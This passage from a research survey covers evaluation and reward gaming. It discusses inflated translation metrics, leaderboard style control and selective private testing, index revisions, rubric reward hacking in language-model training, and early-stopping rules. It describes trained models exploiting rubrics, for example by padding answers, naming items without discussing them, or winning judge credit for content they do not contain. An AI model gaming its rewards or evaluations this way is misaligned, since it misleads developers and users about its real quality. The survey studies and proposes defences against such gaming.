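Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET's scores from other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected, and replaces the inflated scores with its predictions. On the 2024 data, MintAdjust's soft pairwise accuracy was 0.828, the same as COMET's. When Tower-v2-MBR was compared only with its strongest competitors, the figures were 0.685 for MintAdjust and 0.678 for COMET. One version of MintAdjust reached 0.866 over all systems, but the researchers tried 18 versions on the same data. The 2024 results show that switching metrics is not enough, since MetricX and a larger version of COMET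 did no better than COMET.

### The 2025 translation results

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose between candidate translations. Human ratings decided the competition's official ranking. Entrants are still working on this kind of selection. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a selection method that compares candidates with each other in a round-robin vote and, by the team's own account, tracks human judgement much better than standard methods.

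Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that, surprisingly, three simple metrics not trained on human ratings agreed best with people on individual passages. One was chrF, which dates from 2015. For whole translation systems, large language models acting as judges did best, and COMET-22 did much worse than chrF.

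To check whether systems optimised for metrics had affected this result, Lavie and colleagues calculated soft pairwise accuracy for all translation systems and again for a selected set.

| Metric | Trained on past ratings | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| GEMBA-v2, a language model as judge | No | 0.811 | 0.819 |
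| YiSi-1, similarity to a reference | No | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | No | 0.789 | 0.786 |

The two metrics fitted to past ratings did noticeably better on the selected systems, while the others hardly changed. This is consistent with some developers having optimised for trained metrics and so weakened them. Such optimisation cannot be the whole explanation, because COMET-22 still did worse than chrF on the selected systems. The organisers had also chosen harder and longer texts than before, and many of the language pairs were new, so a metric fitted to older ratings might have done worse even without any optimisation.

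### Adjusting rankings for length and style

Some leaderboards estimate how much a stylistic property helps an answer to win and then remove that part from the score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois and others, does this for a benchmark in which a judge compares each model with a fixed baseline. The adjustment fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

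log-odds of winning = model term + prompt term + φ × length difference

The length difference is between the model's answer and the baseline's, and φ measures how much extra length helps. To get the adjusted win rate, the benchmark sets the length difference to zero, calculates the model's probability of winning on each prompt, and averages the results. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

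According to *RainbowPO* (2024), removing the effect of length from the judge's choices raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena did not yet adjust for style, so its rankings still included any effect of length on votes. The judge had therefore probably given length more weight than the voters did.

Arena introduced its own adjustment, style control, in August 2024. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

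log-odds that A beats B = θA − θB + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + γ₃s₃ + γ₄s₄

θA and θB are the strengths of the two models. The s terms are the differences between their answers in length and in the use of headings, bold type and lists, and each γ is the weight of one difference. Arena fits strengths and style weights to the votes together, then ranks models on θ alone. The γs are weights fitted to an outcome, but the leaderboard uses them to take credit away.

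Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes, a lead of 100 points, and its longer answers account for 0.4 of the log-odds in every comparison. Adjusting for length lowers the log-odds from 0.58 to 0.18, which corresponds to 54% of votes and a lead of about 30 points.

Such changes can reorder a leaderboard. When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang presented the method in *Does style matter?* (2024), GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B moved up. Li and colleagues then applied the same adjustment to Arena-Hard, which raised its rank correlation with Arena's style-controlled ranking for difficult English prompts from 0.949 to 0.986. The paper's claim of a 98.6% correlation with human preferences is based on the adjusted figure.

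They also gave three models different style instructions to test whether style control stops gaming. The table shows the results for one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Instruction | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the ordinary score by 9 points, enough to move a model past competitors, and style control removed the whole advantage. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot game the adjusted score through length or formatting. But the table suggests that the adjustment can overcorrect. Extra formatting raised the ordinary score by only 0.4 points, yet after style control the formatted version scored 6.8 points below the normal one. A single weight for all models will penalize too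 heavily any model whose formatting did not win it votes.

Length control is incomplete as well. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length the researchers asked for. Some of this may be a real difference in quality, since answers can be too short to be useful or too long to read.

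The main objection to these adjustments is that style may be part of quality. Singhal and colleagues' experiments suggested that extra words sometimes contain something useful, and subtracting γ removes that part of the advantage too. In the example above, A's fair lead could be anywhere from 30 to 100 points, and more votes of the same kind would not narrow the range.

### Private testing and selective reporting

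A developer can also raise its leaderboard position by testing several versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and others, reports that Arena let a small group of companies test many models privately and release only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon did this most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

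Luck alone would produce a much smaller gain. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a model's score is about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of ten identical models would appear about 10 points better than it is. A gain of 100 points requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

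A gain that came from luck disappears after release as new votes arrive, provided Arena does not count the votes from the private test. If voters really preferred the variant, the advantage remains, and whether it is progress depends on why they preferred it. Singh and others also entered private variants on the real site and found that even a few could give an advantage when the models were identical or nearly so.

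Unequal access to votes could have a larger effect in the long run. In a passage quoted by *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and others report that Arena showed closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer closed models. The developers of closed models therefore collected more data on voters' preferences, which they could use in training. The paper concludes that this leads to overfitting to Arena rather than better models in general.

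LMArena replied that any company could submit models, and that it was not unfair to others if one company chose to test more. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. It rejected some of the proposed rules but said it would work on a new way of sampling models. The reply answers the charge of favouritism better than it answers the statistical point, because picking the best of many variants inflates a score even when every company may do it.

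Earlier the same month, LMArena had announced policy changes after a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The publicly released version later ranked about thirty places lower. This gap is unusually direct evidence of adaptation to a leaderboard, since the two versions share a name and a developer but only one was tuned for the kind of answer that voters reward.

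### When the index changes instead of the models

Metric drift can come from developers who adapt or from a benchmark maker who revises the index. For a score that is a weighted sum of test results, the change from one date to the next splits into two parts:

change = (old weights × change in results) + (change in weights × new results)

with each part summed over all tests. A test that enters the index has an old weight of zero, and one that leaves has a new weight of zero. The first part reflects what models do, whether through progress or gaming, and the second reflects the revision.

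In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used index of model performance, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 on version 4.3 of the index. The same model had scored 61 on version 4.1.1. If its settings were the same in both, the revision to the index accounts for the whole 8-point drop.

In a hypothetical index of three equally weighted tests, model A scores 95, 60 and 28, an average of 61, and model B scores 90, 58 and 29, an average of 59. The index maker replaces the first test, which has become too easy, with a harder one on which A scores 71 and B scores 78. A's average falls to 53 and B's to 55, so B now ranks above A, although neither model has changed.

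Replacing easy tests is reasonable, because a test that every strong model passes no longer distinguishes among them. But scores from different versions are then not directly comparable. To measure progress across a revision, the index maker has to run some of the same models on both versions. Even then, subtracting the average difference would not be enough in this example, because the revision lowers A's score by 8 points and B's by only 4.

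Indices based on item response theory can include old and new tests in a single fit, which avoids an abrupt break. But each new fit re-estimates every capability and difficulty, so an old model's score can shift when new results arrive for other models. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected test scores unchanged, so the index maker has to set the scale by convention, for instance by assigning fixed values to two models.

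### Telling gaming from progress

It is rarely clear why a score has risen. Between rankings, developers change their models, training data and style of answering, while the site's visitors and their questions change too. Better answers and better gaming both raise the score, and developers seldom publish the versions needed for a comparison.

A benchmark's correlation with human judgement can also fall without any gaming. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with quality. If later models vary only half as much in quality, and the benchmark's random errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.72. This may partly explain why translation metrics did so much worse when Pombal and colleagues compared Tower-v2-MBR only with the strongest systems.

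The clearest results come from comparisons that hold the model fixed. Kovacs and colleagues selected from the same 128 translations each time, so differences in the human ratings came from the selection. Li and colleagues gave each of their models several style instructions, and Singh and colleagues entered identical models more than once. Leaderboard histories contain few such comparisons.

Fresh human ratings also help, and machine translation researchers collect them every year. These ratings made it possible to detect Tower-v2-MBR's inflated scores within one competition. But Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why simple metrics had overtaken trained ones in 2025, even with ratings for 16 language pairs and about 20 systems in each, and they called for further analysis.

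## Tests of other methods for keeping criteria robust

Style control on leaderboards, random dropout of criteria, reward targets, and weights based on how hard a property is to game all change how much a property counts. Researchers have also tried to limit gaming by changing how criteria combine into a score, what the criteria require, what a reward model learns from, and when training stops.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

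In a hypothetical case, a parent writes that a baby has a fever. The rubric gives 40% of the weight to recommending urgent care, 30% to mentioning fluids and 30% to explaining how to take a temperature.

| Answer | Urgent care | Fluids | Temperature | Weighted sum | Credit only if all three hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1 |

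Under the weighted sum, answer B outscores answer A even though only A gives the essential advice. Requiring all three criteria gives neither answer credit, so the stricter rule cannot rank A above B either, but it does change the incentive in training. Suppose the model recommends urgent care in 20% of its answers and meets each easy criterion in 60%, independently of the others. Under the weighted sum, a rise of 10 percentage points in urgent-care advice adds 0.040 to the average score, and the same rise in mentions of fluids adds 0.030. If all three criteria must hold, the additions are 0.036 and 0.012, so improving on the essential criterion raises the score three times as much as improving equally on an easy one, compared with 1.3 times under the weighted sum.

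*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses this idea in a method called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts a rubric's criteria, usually 20 to 30, into two to five groups that follow the phases of the task. For urgent medical questions, the phases are ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Each group has the combined weight of its criteria, and the judge gives it a single yes or no. ProRubric adds the groups' scores, so success in one group can still offset failure in another.

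The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with Doubao-mini as the training judge, and scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed, conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both and agreed with doctors' verdicts almost as well as doctors agreed with one another. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

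| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Appropriateness stayed at about 25 even when the researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria (about one in seven of the total) and gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight. These weights reflected importance, but weights fitted to outcomes may have the same problem. With 20 or 30 criteria, a model can make up for a low score on even a triple-weighted criterion by scoring well on others.

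In the medical tests, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A single overall grade for the whole list worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric with partial credit (36.3). These results are therefore stronger evidence against adding up separate verdicts than for strict all-or-nothing groups. ProRubric had a clearer advantage on science questions, where it recovered 7.5 points and none of the simpler alternatives recovered more than 3.2.

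Strict groups can also give the model less to learn from. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single group, all the responses in about two thirds of the sets received the same reward, as answers A and B do above, so the model could learn nothing from those sets.

Training with any of these rewards made the model's answers less appropriate. The untrained model scored high on appropriateness partly because it gave cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria. But training with ProRubric lengthened answers from 3,000 to 9,800 characters, because adding material that satisfies another group of criteria still raises the reward.

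Judges that saw no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved the medical answers. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers two thirds of the time, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers 80% of the time. GPT-5.6-luna is the more independent judge because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written the grouped criteria. Still, GPT-5.6-luna ranked the different rewards in almost the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

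A simpler method did better than ProRubric on both medical measures. The researchers trained the same model to imitate example answers from a published collection, each rated the best of six using a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score was slightly higher than ProRubric's (35.1 against 34.7). The model lost about five points on medical and science exam questions, while ProRubric's scores held steady or improved. Still, the result resembles what Pombal and colleagues found in translation, where using a metric to select training examples did less harm than using it to select the final output.

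The researchers also detected the problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points, deleting the most important advice lowered it by 2.2, and recommending a needless test lowered it by 5.8. A developer who fits weights to outcomes could run the same check after every re-estimate, before a model can exploit the new weights.

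### Updating criteria during training

DR Tulu (2025) uses evolving rubrics that add penalties for exploits seen in training. Each penalty therefore comes only after the gaming has started. It also has to come before every response uses the exploit, because a penalty shared by all the responses in a group has no effect in group-based training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, criticise most adaptive methods for revising criteria from the current batch and discarding what earlier batches revealed. In their system, a language model examines the responses at each training step for signs of gaming and for faults in the rubric. A second model summarises these reports, retrieves the four most recent summaries, searches older records for similar cases, and revises the rubric. It can tighten a criterion to counter a known trick, raise the standard once the model being trained meets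 the existing criteria, or leave the rubric unchanged.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for up to 400 steps under four arrangements. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Rubric used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| First rubric, never revised | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| Final rubric from AMARIS, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |
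| Revised with memory (AMARIS) | 41.2 | 35.5 |

Revision without memory hardly improved on the first rubric. Memory added about two points, and Wu and colleagues report that it also reduced back-and-forth edits, much as pooling data from all rounds stopped the alternation in Björkegren and colleagues' simulation. But a model trained on the final rubric from the start did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from having a better rubric and little from changing it during training.

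GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the gain on it cannot come from fooling a judge. But it has only 198 questions, so a two-point gain is about four questions. Wu and colleagues calculated their margins of error by testing the same trained model several times, not by repeating the training. The method also uses a lot of compute, at about 2.7 million tokens per step, or over a billion for a full run.

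In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present RACE, a method that looks for groups of responses that differ in content but receive nearly equal rewards. RACE skips those groups when it trains the model and saves them for training the rubric generator. It starts updating the generator once high, nearly equal rewards have become common. The researchers report that RACE did better than a fixed update schedule on all eight tasks they tested.

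RACE would react late to gaming, and might make it worse. As with variance weights, a trick that half the responses use looks informative, so RACE would keep training on it. The rubric generator then learns to widen the gap between two saved responses, but the old rubric determines which counts as better, with a fixed rule to break ties. If the old rubric slightly favoured a trick, the new one would favour it more.

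### Counterfactual cases and evidence checks

A judge can give an answer credit for something it does not contain. In an example from *MetaRubric*, a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives, but the judge gives credit when the model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had met a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but probably not enough to explain rates this high.

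One method pairs each prompt with a counterfactual version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age from 40 to 60. Each version has its own rubric, so a stock answer that ignores the patient's age cannot meet the criteria that depend on it. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. The answer's credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three scores.

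After each stage of training, the method adjusts the weights by group. A group contains criteria that have the same importance class and respond in the same way to the changed fact. The new weights follow from

weight = base weight × eᵗ

new t = old t + 0.1 × (group's error rate − average error rate)

The base weights are 4, 5, 6 and 8 for the four importance classes. If the model fails a group's criteria 60% of the time and the average is 40%, t rises by 0.02 and the weight by 2%. No weight can rise more than 20% above its base, so a "nice-to-have" criterion can reach at most 4.8, and a "must-have" cannot fall below 5. Another rule keeps neighbouring classes in order among criteria that respond to the changed fact in the same way.

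This rule gives the most extra weight to criteria that no response meets, which variance weights would ignore. Its effect on gaming depends on the grader that measures the errors. If the grader accepts a trick, the error rate falls and the criterion loses weight, which incidentally reduces the reward for the trick. If the grader rejects it, the criterion gains weight, and the trick goes unrewarded only if the reward judge rejects it too. GPT-5.4-mini was both the grader and the reward judge, so the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

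The method can also reword one criterion at a time. It accepts a revision only if the new wording agrees better with reference verdicts on 20 held-out cases and a separate review confirms that the requirement has not changed. This protects the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does. However, GPT-5.4-mini also supplied the reference verdicts and carried out the review.

The method uses counterfactual cases to anticipate one kind of gaming, the stock answer, and changes the weights and wordings in response to errors the model has already made. On PubMedQA, a set of 500 medical research questions with an answer key, it beat ordinary training with a fixed rubric by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three small models. It beat the best alternative training algorithm by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points, and with 500 questions and one training run per method, those three leads could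 all be due to chance.

Freezing both the weights and the wording lowered the HealthBench-Hard score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 13.0 to about 9.9, which suggests that adaptation helped. When the researchers trained the model again with the final rubric fixed, it scored only 9.0, compared with 8.8 for an untrained model and 10.6 after ordinary training. They conclude that the sequence of changes matters, because criteria that suit a late stage may not suit an early one. The results from AMARIS suggest the opposite, and each figure comes from a single run, so an unlucky run could explain the difference.

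### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the tricks first. Their method, RubricArmor, alternates between attack and repair:

1. A language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The usual judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
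4. The revision stands if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacker writes an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repair adds a check on the location. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change.

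They weighted all the criteria equally and tested the rubrics on pairs of responses from nine collections. In each pair, one response was known to be better.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Correct pairs, average of nine collections |
|---|---|
| Directly from the question | 70.1% |
| With repairs for defects it only described | 71.7% |
| With responses that were not deliberately bad | 72.8% |
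| Best rival method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The second and third rows suggest that the benefit depends on having an actual bad response with a confirmed defect. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped little. Longer rubrics do not explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

They then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 questions, with GPT-4.1 as the test judge. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures. The weakest model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3% with RubricArmor, compared with 22.8% with the best rival method. For the strongest model, RubricArmor led the best rival by only 0.3 points (42.4% against 42.1%).

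RubricArmor is the clearest attempt here to anticipate gaming, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that it reduces gaming is indirect, since they infer this from good scores after adjusting for length and style. A direct test would train a model for a long time and check whether the gap between proxy score and gold score grows more slowly. The attacker makes at most seven attempts per rubric, while a model in training tries many thousands of responses and may find tricks the attacker missed. If the quality judge mistakes a sound answer for a defective one, the repair adds that mistake to the rubric.

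### Changing what a reward model learns from

Reward models have no list of criteria to revise, so researchers change the training data or the model's structure. They try to separate properties that were correlated in past answers, such as quality and length, because the correlation makes it hard to tell from past data how much weight each should get.

ODIN, an early method from 2024, separates length from quality in the reward model, so that training can reward quality without rewarding length. Crome (2025) uses "causal rubrics" and trains the reward model on changes to causal and to spurious features. One pair of answers might differ only in whether a fact is right, and another only in length. If the second pair is labeled a tie, the reward model should learn to give length no weight.

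Both approaches need a developer to know which properties to separate, because any trick that nobody has labeled as spurious remains in the reward. These properties are hard to judge. Singhal and colleagues found, for example, that removing the influence of length improved answers to technical questions but made conversations worse.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, concentrate on a different weakness. They argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from a reward's failure to tell excellent responses from merely very good ones. A standard result about training shows why this could matter so much. If training penalises distance from the original model with strength β, the best attainable model gives each response a probability proportional to

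original probability × e^(reward/β)

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical model with β = 0.5, where poor, ordinary, very good and excellent answers deserve rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6.

| Answers | Before training | After, correct rewards | After, poor and ordinary swapped | After, very good and excellent swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 40% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
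| Very good | 9% | 13.9% | 14.0% | 99.6% |
| Excellent | 1% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 0.2% |

Swapping the ranks of poor and ordinary answers puts 40% of random pairs in the wrong order but does almost no damage. Excellent answers almost disappear when they are swapped with very good ones, even though this affects only 0.2% of pairs. The model still ends up very good, but if the overrated 9% had been poor answers with a clever trick, nearly every answer would have become poor by the same arithmetic.

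Weights fitted to outcomes are vulnerable to this problem because they depend on past responses, few of which are excellent. Zhang and colleagues propose taking excellent examples from elsewhere, such as stronger models, and writing criteria that distinguish among them. A reward model trained directly on these examples might learn superficial features of their source, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a rubric is less sensitive to such features. They report that rubric rewards substantially reduced over-optimisation. In a comparison by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, this method judged 74.0% of labelled pairs correctly, the best result among RubricArmor's rivals.

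### Stopping before the reward does harm

A developer who cannot repair the reward can still limit how far a model optimises it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study this in small simulated worlds, where a program moves between states by choosing actions. They describe the program's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is then

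r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + … + rₖfₖ

where f₁ is the frequency of the first combination of state and action, and r₁ is the reward for it. This has the same form as a rubric score. The proxy and the true reward are two sets of weights on the same frequencies, and the angle between them, adjusted for the behaviour that is possible in that world, measures how much they differ.

A training step raises the true reward if it points less than 90° away from the true weights. If the developer knows that the proxy is within 30° of the true weights, any step less than 60° from the proxy will raise the true reward. A step 70° from the proxy still raises the proxy score, but it could be anywhere from 40° to 100° from the true weights, so it might lower the true reward. Early in training, steps can point almost straight towards a higher proxy score. Later, the limits of what is possible force them to turn, which increases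 their angle from the proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometric view to derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, and they bound how much reward can be lost by stopping early. In the example, a cautious developer stops at the 70° step and misses a real improvement if the true angle is 40°. This guarantee also depends on a reliable limit for the angle between proxy and truth. If the limit is too low, training continues into the harmful region, and if it is too high, training stops sooner than necessary.

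In a survey of simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, counting even very small falls. In experiments where it kept rising, stopping early would only have lost reward. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and the proxies, so it doesn't show how often rubrics for language models fail.

Nobody has measured the angle for a rubric, so developers must rely on warning signs, such as a falling gold score or the probability gap that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In some cases these signs would come too late. In retrained versions of the medical models from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, before the second checkpoint. With ProRubric it was still 50.3 at that point. The researchers also tried a penalty on distance from the original model, which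 limits optimisation without a fixed stopping point. The penalty restored appropriateness only when it was so strong that the model learned almost nothing.

### Assumptions and evidence

The last column of the table covers whether the evaluation is independent of training. Using an answer key or existing labels avoids sharing a judge with training, but a model could score well on either and still be gaming its rubric.

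| Method | What it assumes | Evidence | Did the test judge take part in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | Criteria form groups that should succeed or fail together | Less harm than a weighted sum in three runs, but less appropriate than no training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the groups but gave no rewards; GPT-5.6-luna took no part |
| AMARIS | A language model can recognise gaming and correct the rubric | About two points over a fixed rubric, without repeated training runs | GPQA-Diamond uses an answer key |
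| *MetaRubric* | One changed fact exposes stock answers, and the grader measures errors accurately | Small leads over the best alternatives, one run each | No, but GPT-5.5 has the same developer as the training judge; PubMedQA uses an answer key |
| RubricArmor | An attacker can find the tricks that training would find | 77.1% on labelled pairs against 74.0% for the best rival; first on 13 of 15 measures after training | Existing labels for the rubrics; GPT-4.1 for the trained models |
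| *Chasing the Tail* | Excellent examples are available from other sources | 74.0% on labelled pairs against 70.1% for rubrics written directly | Existing labels in that comparison |
| Early stopping | The developer can limit the angle between proxy and true reward | A proof, and experiments in small simulated worlds | No judge, because the true reward is known |
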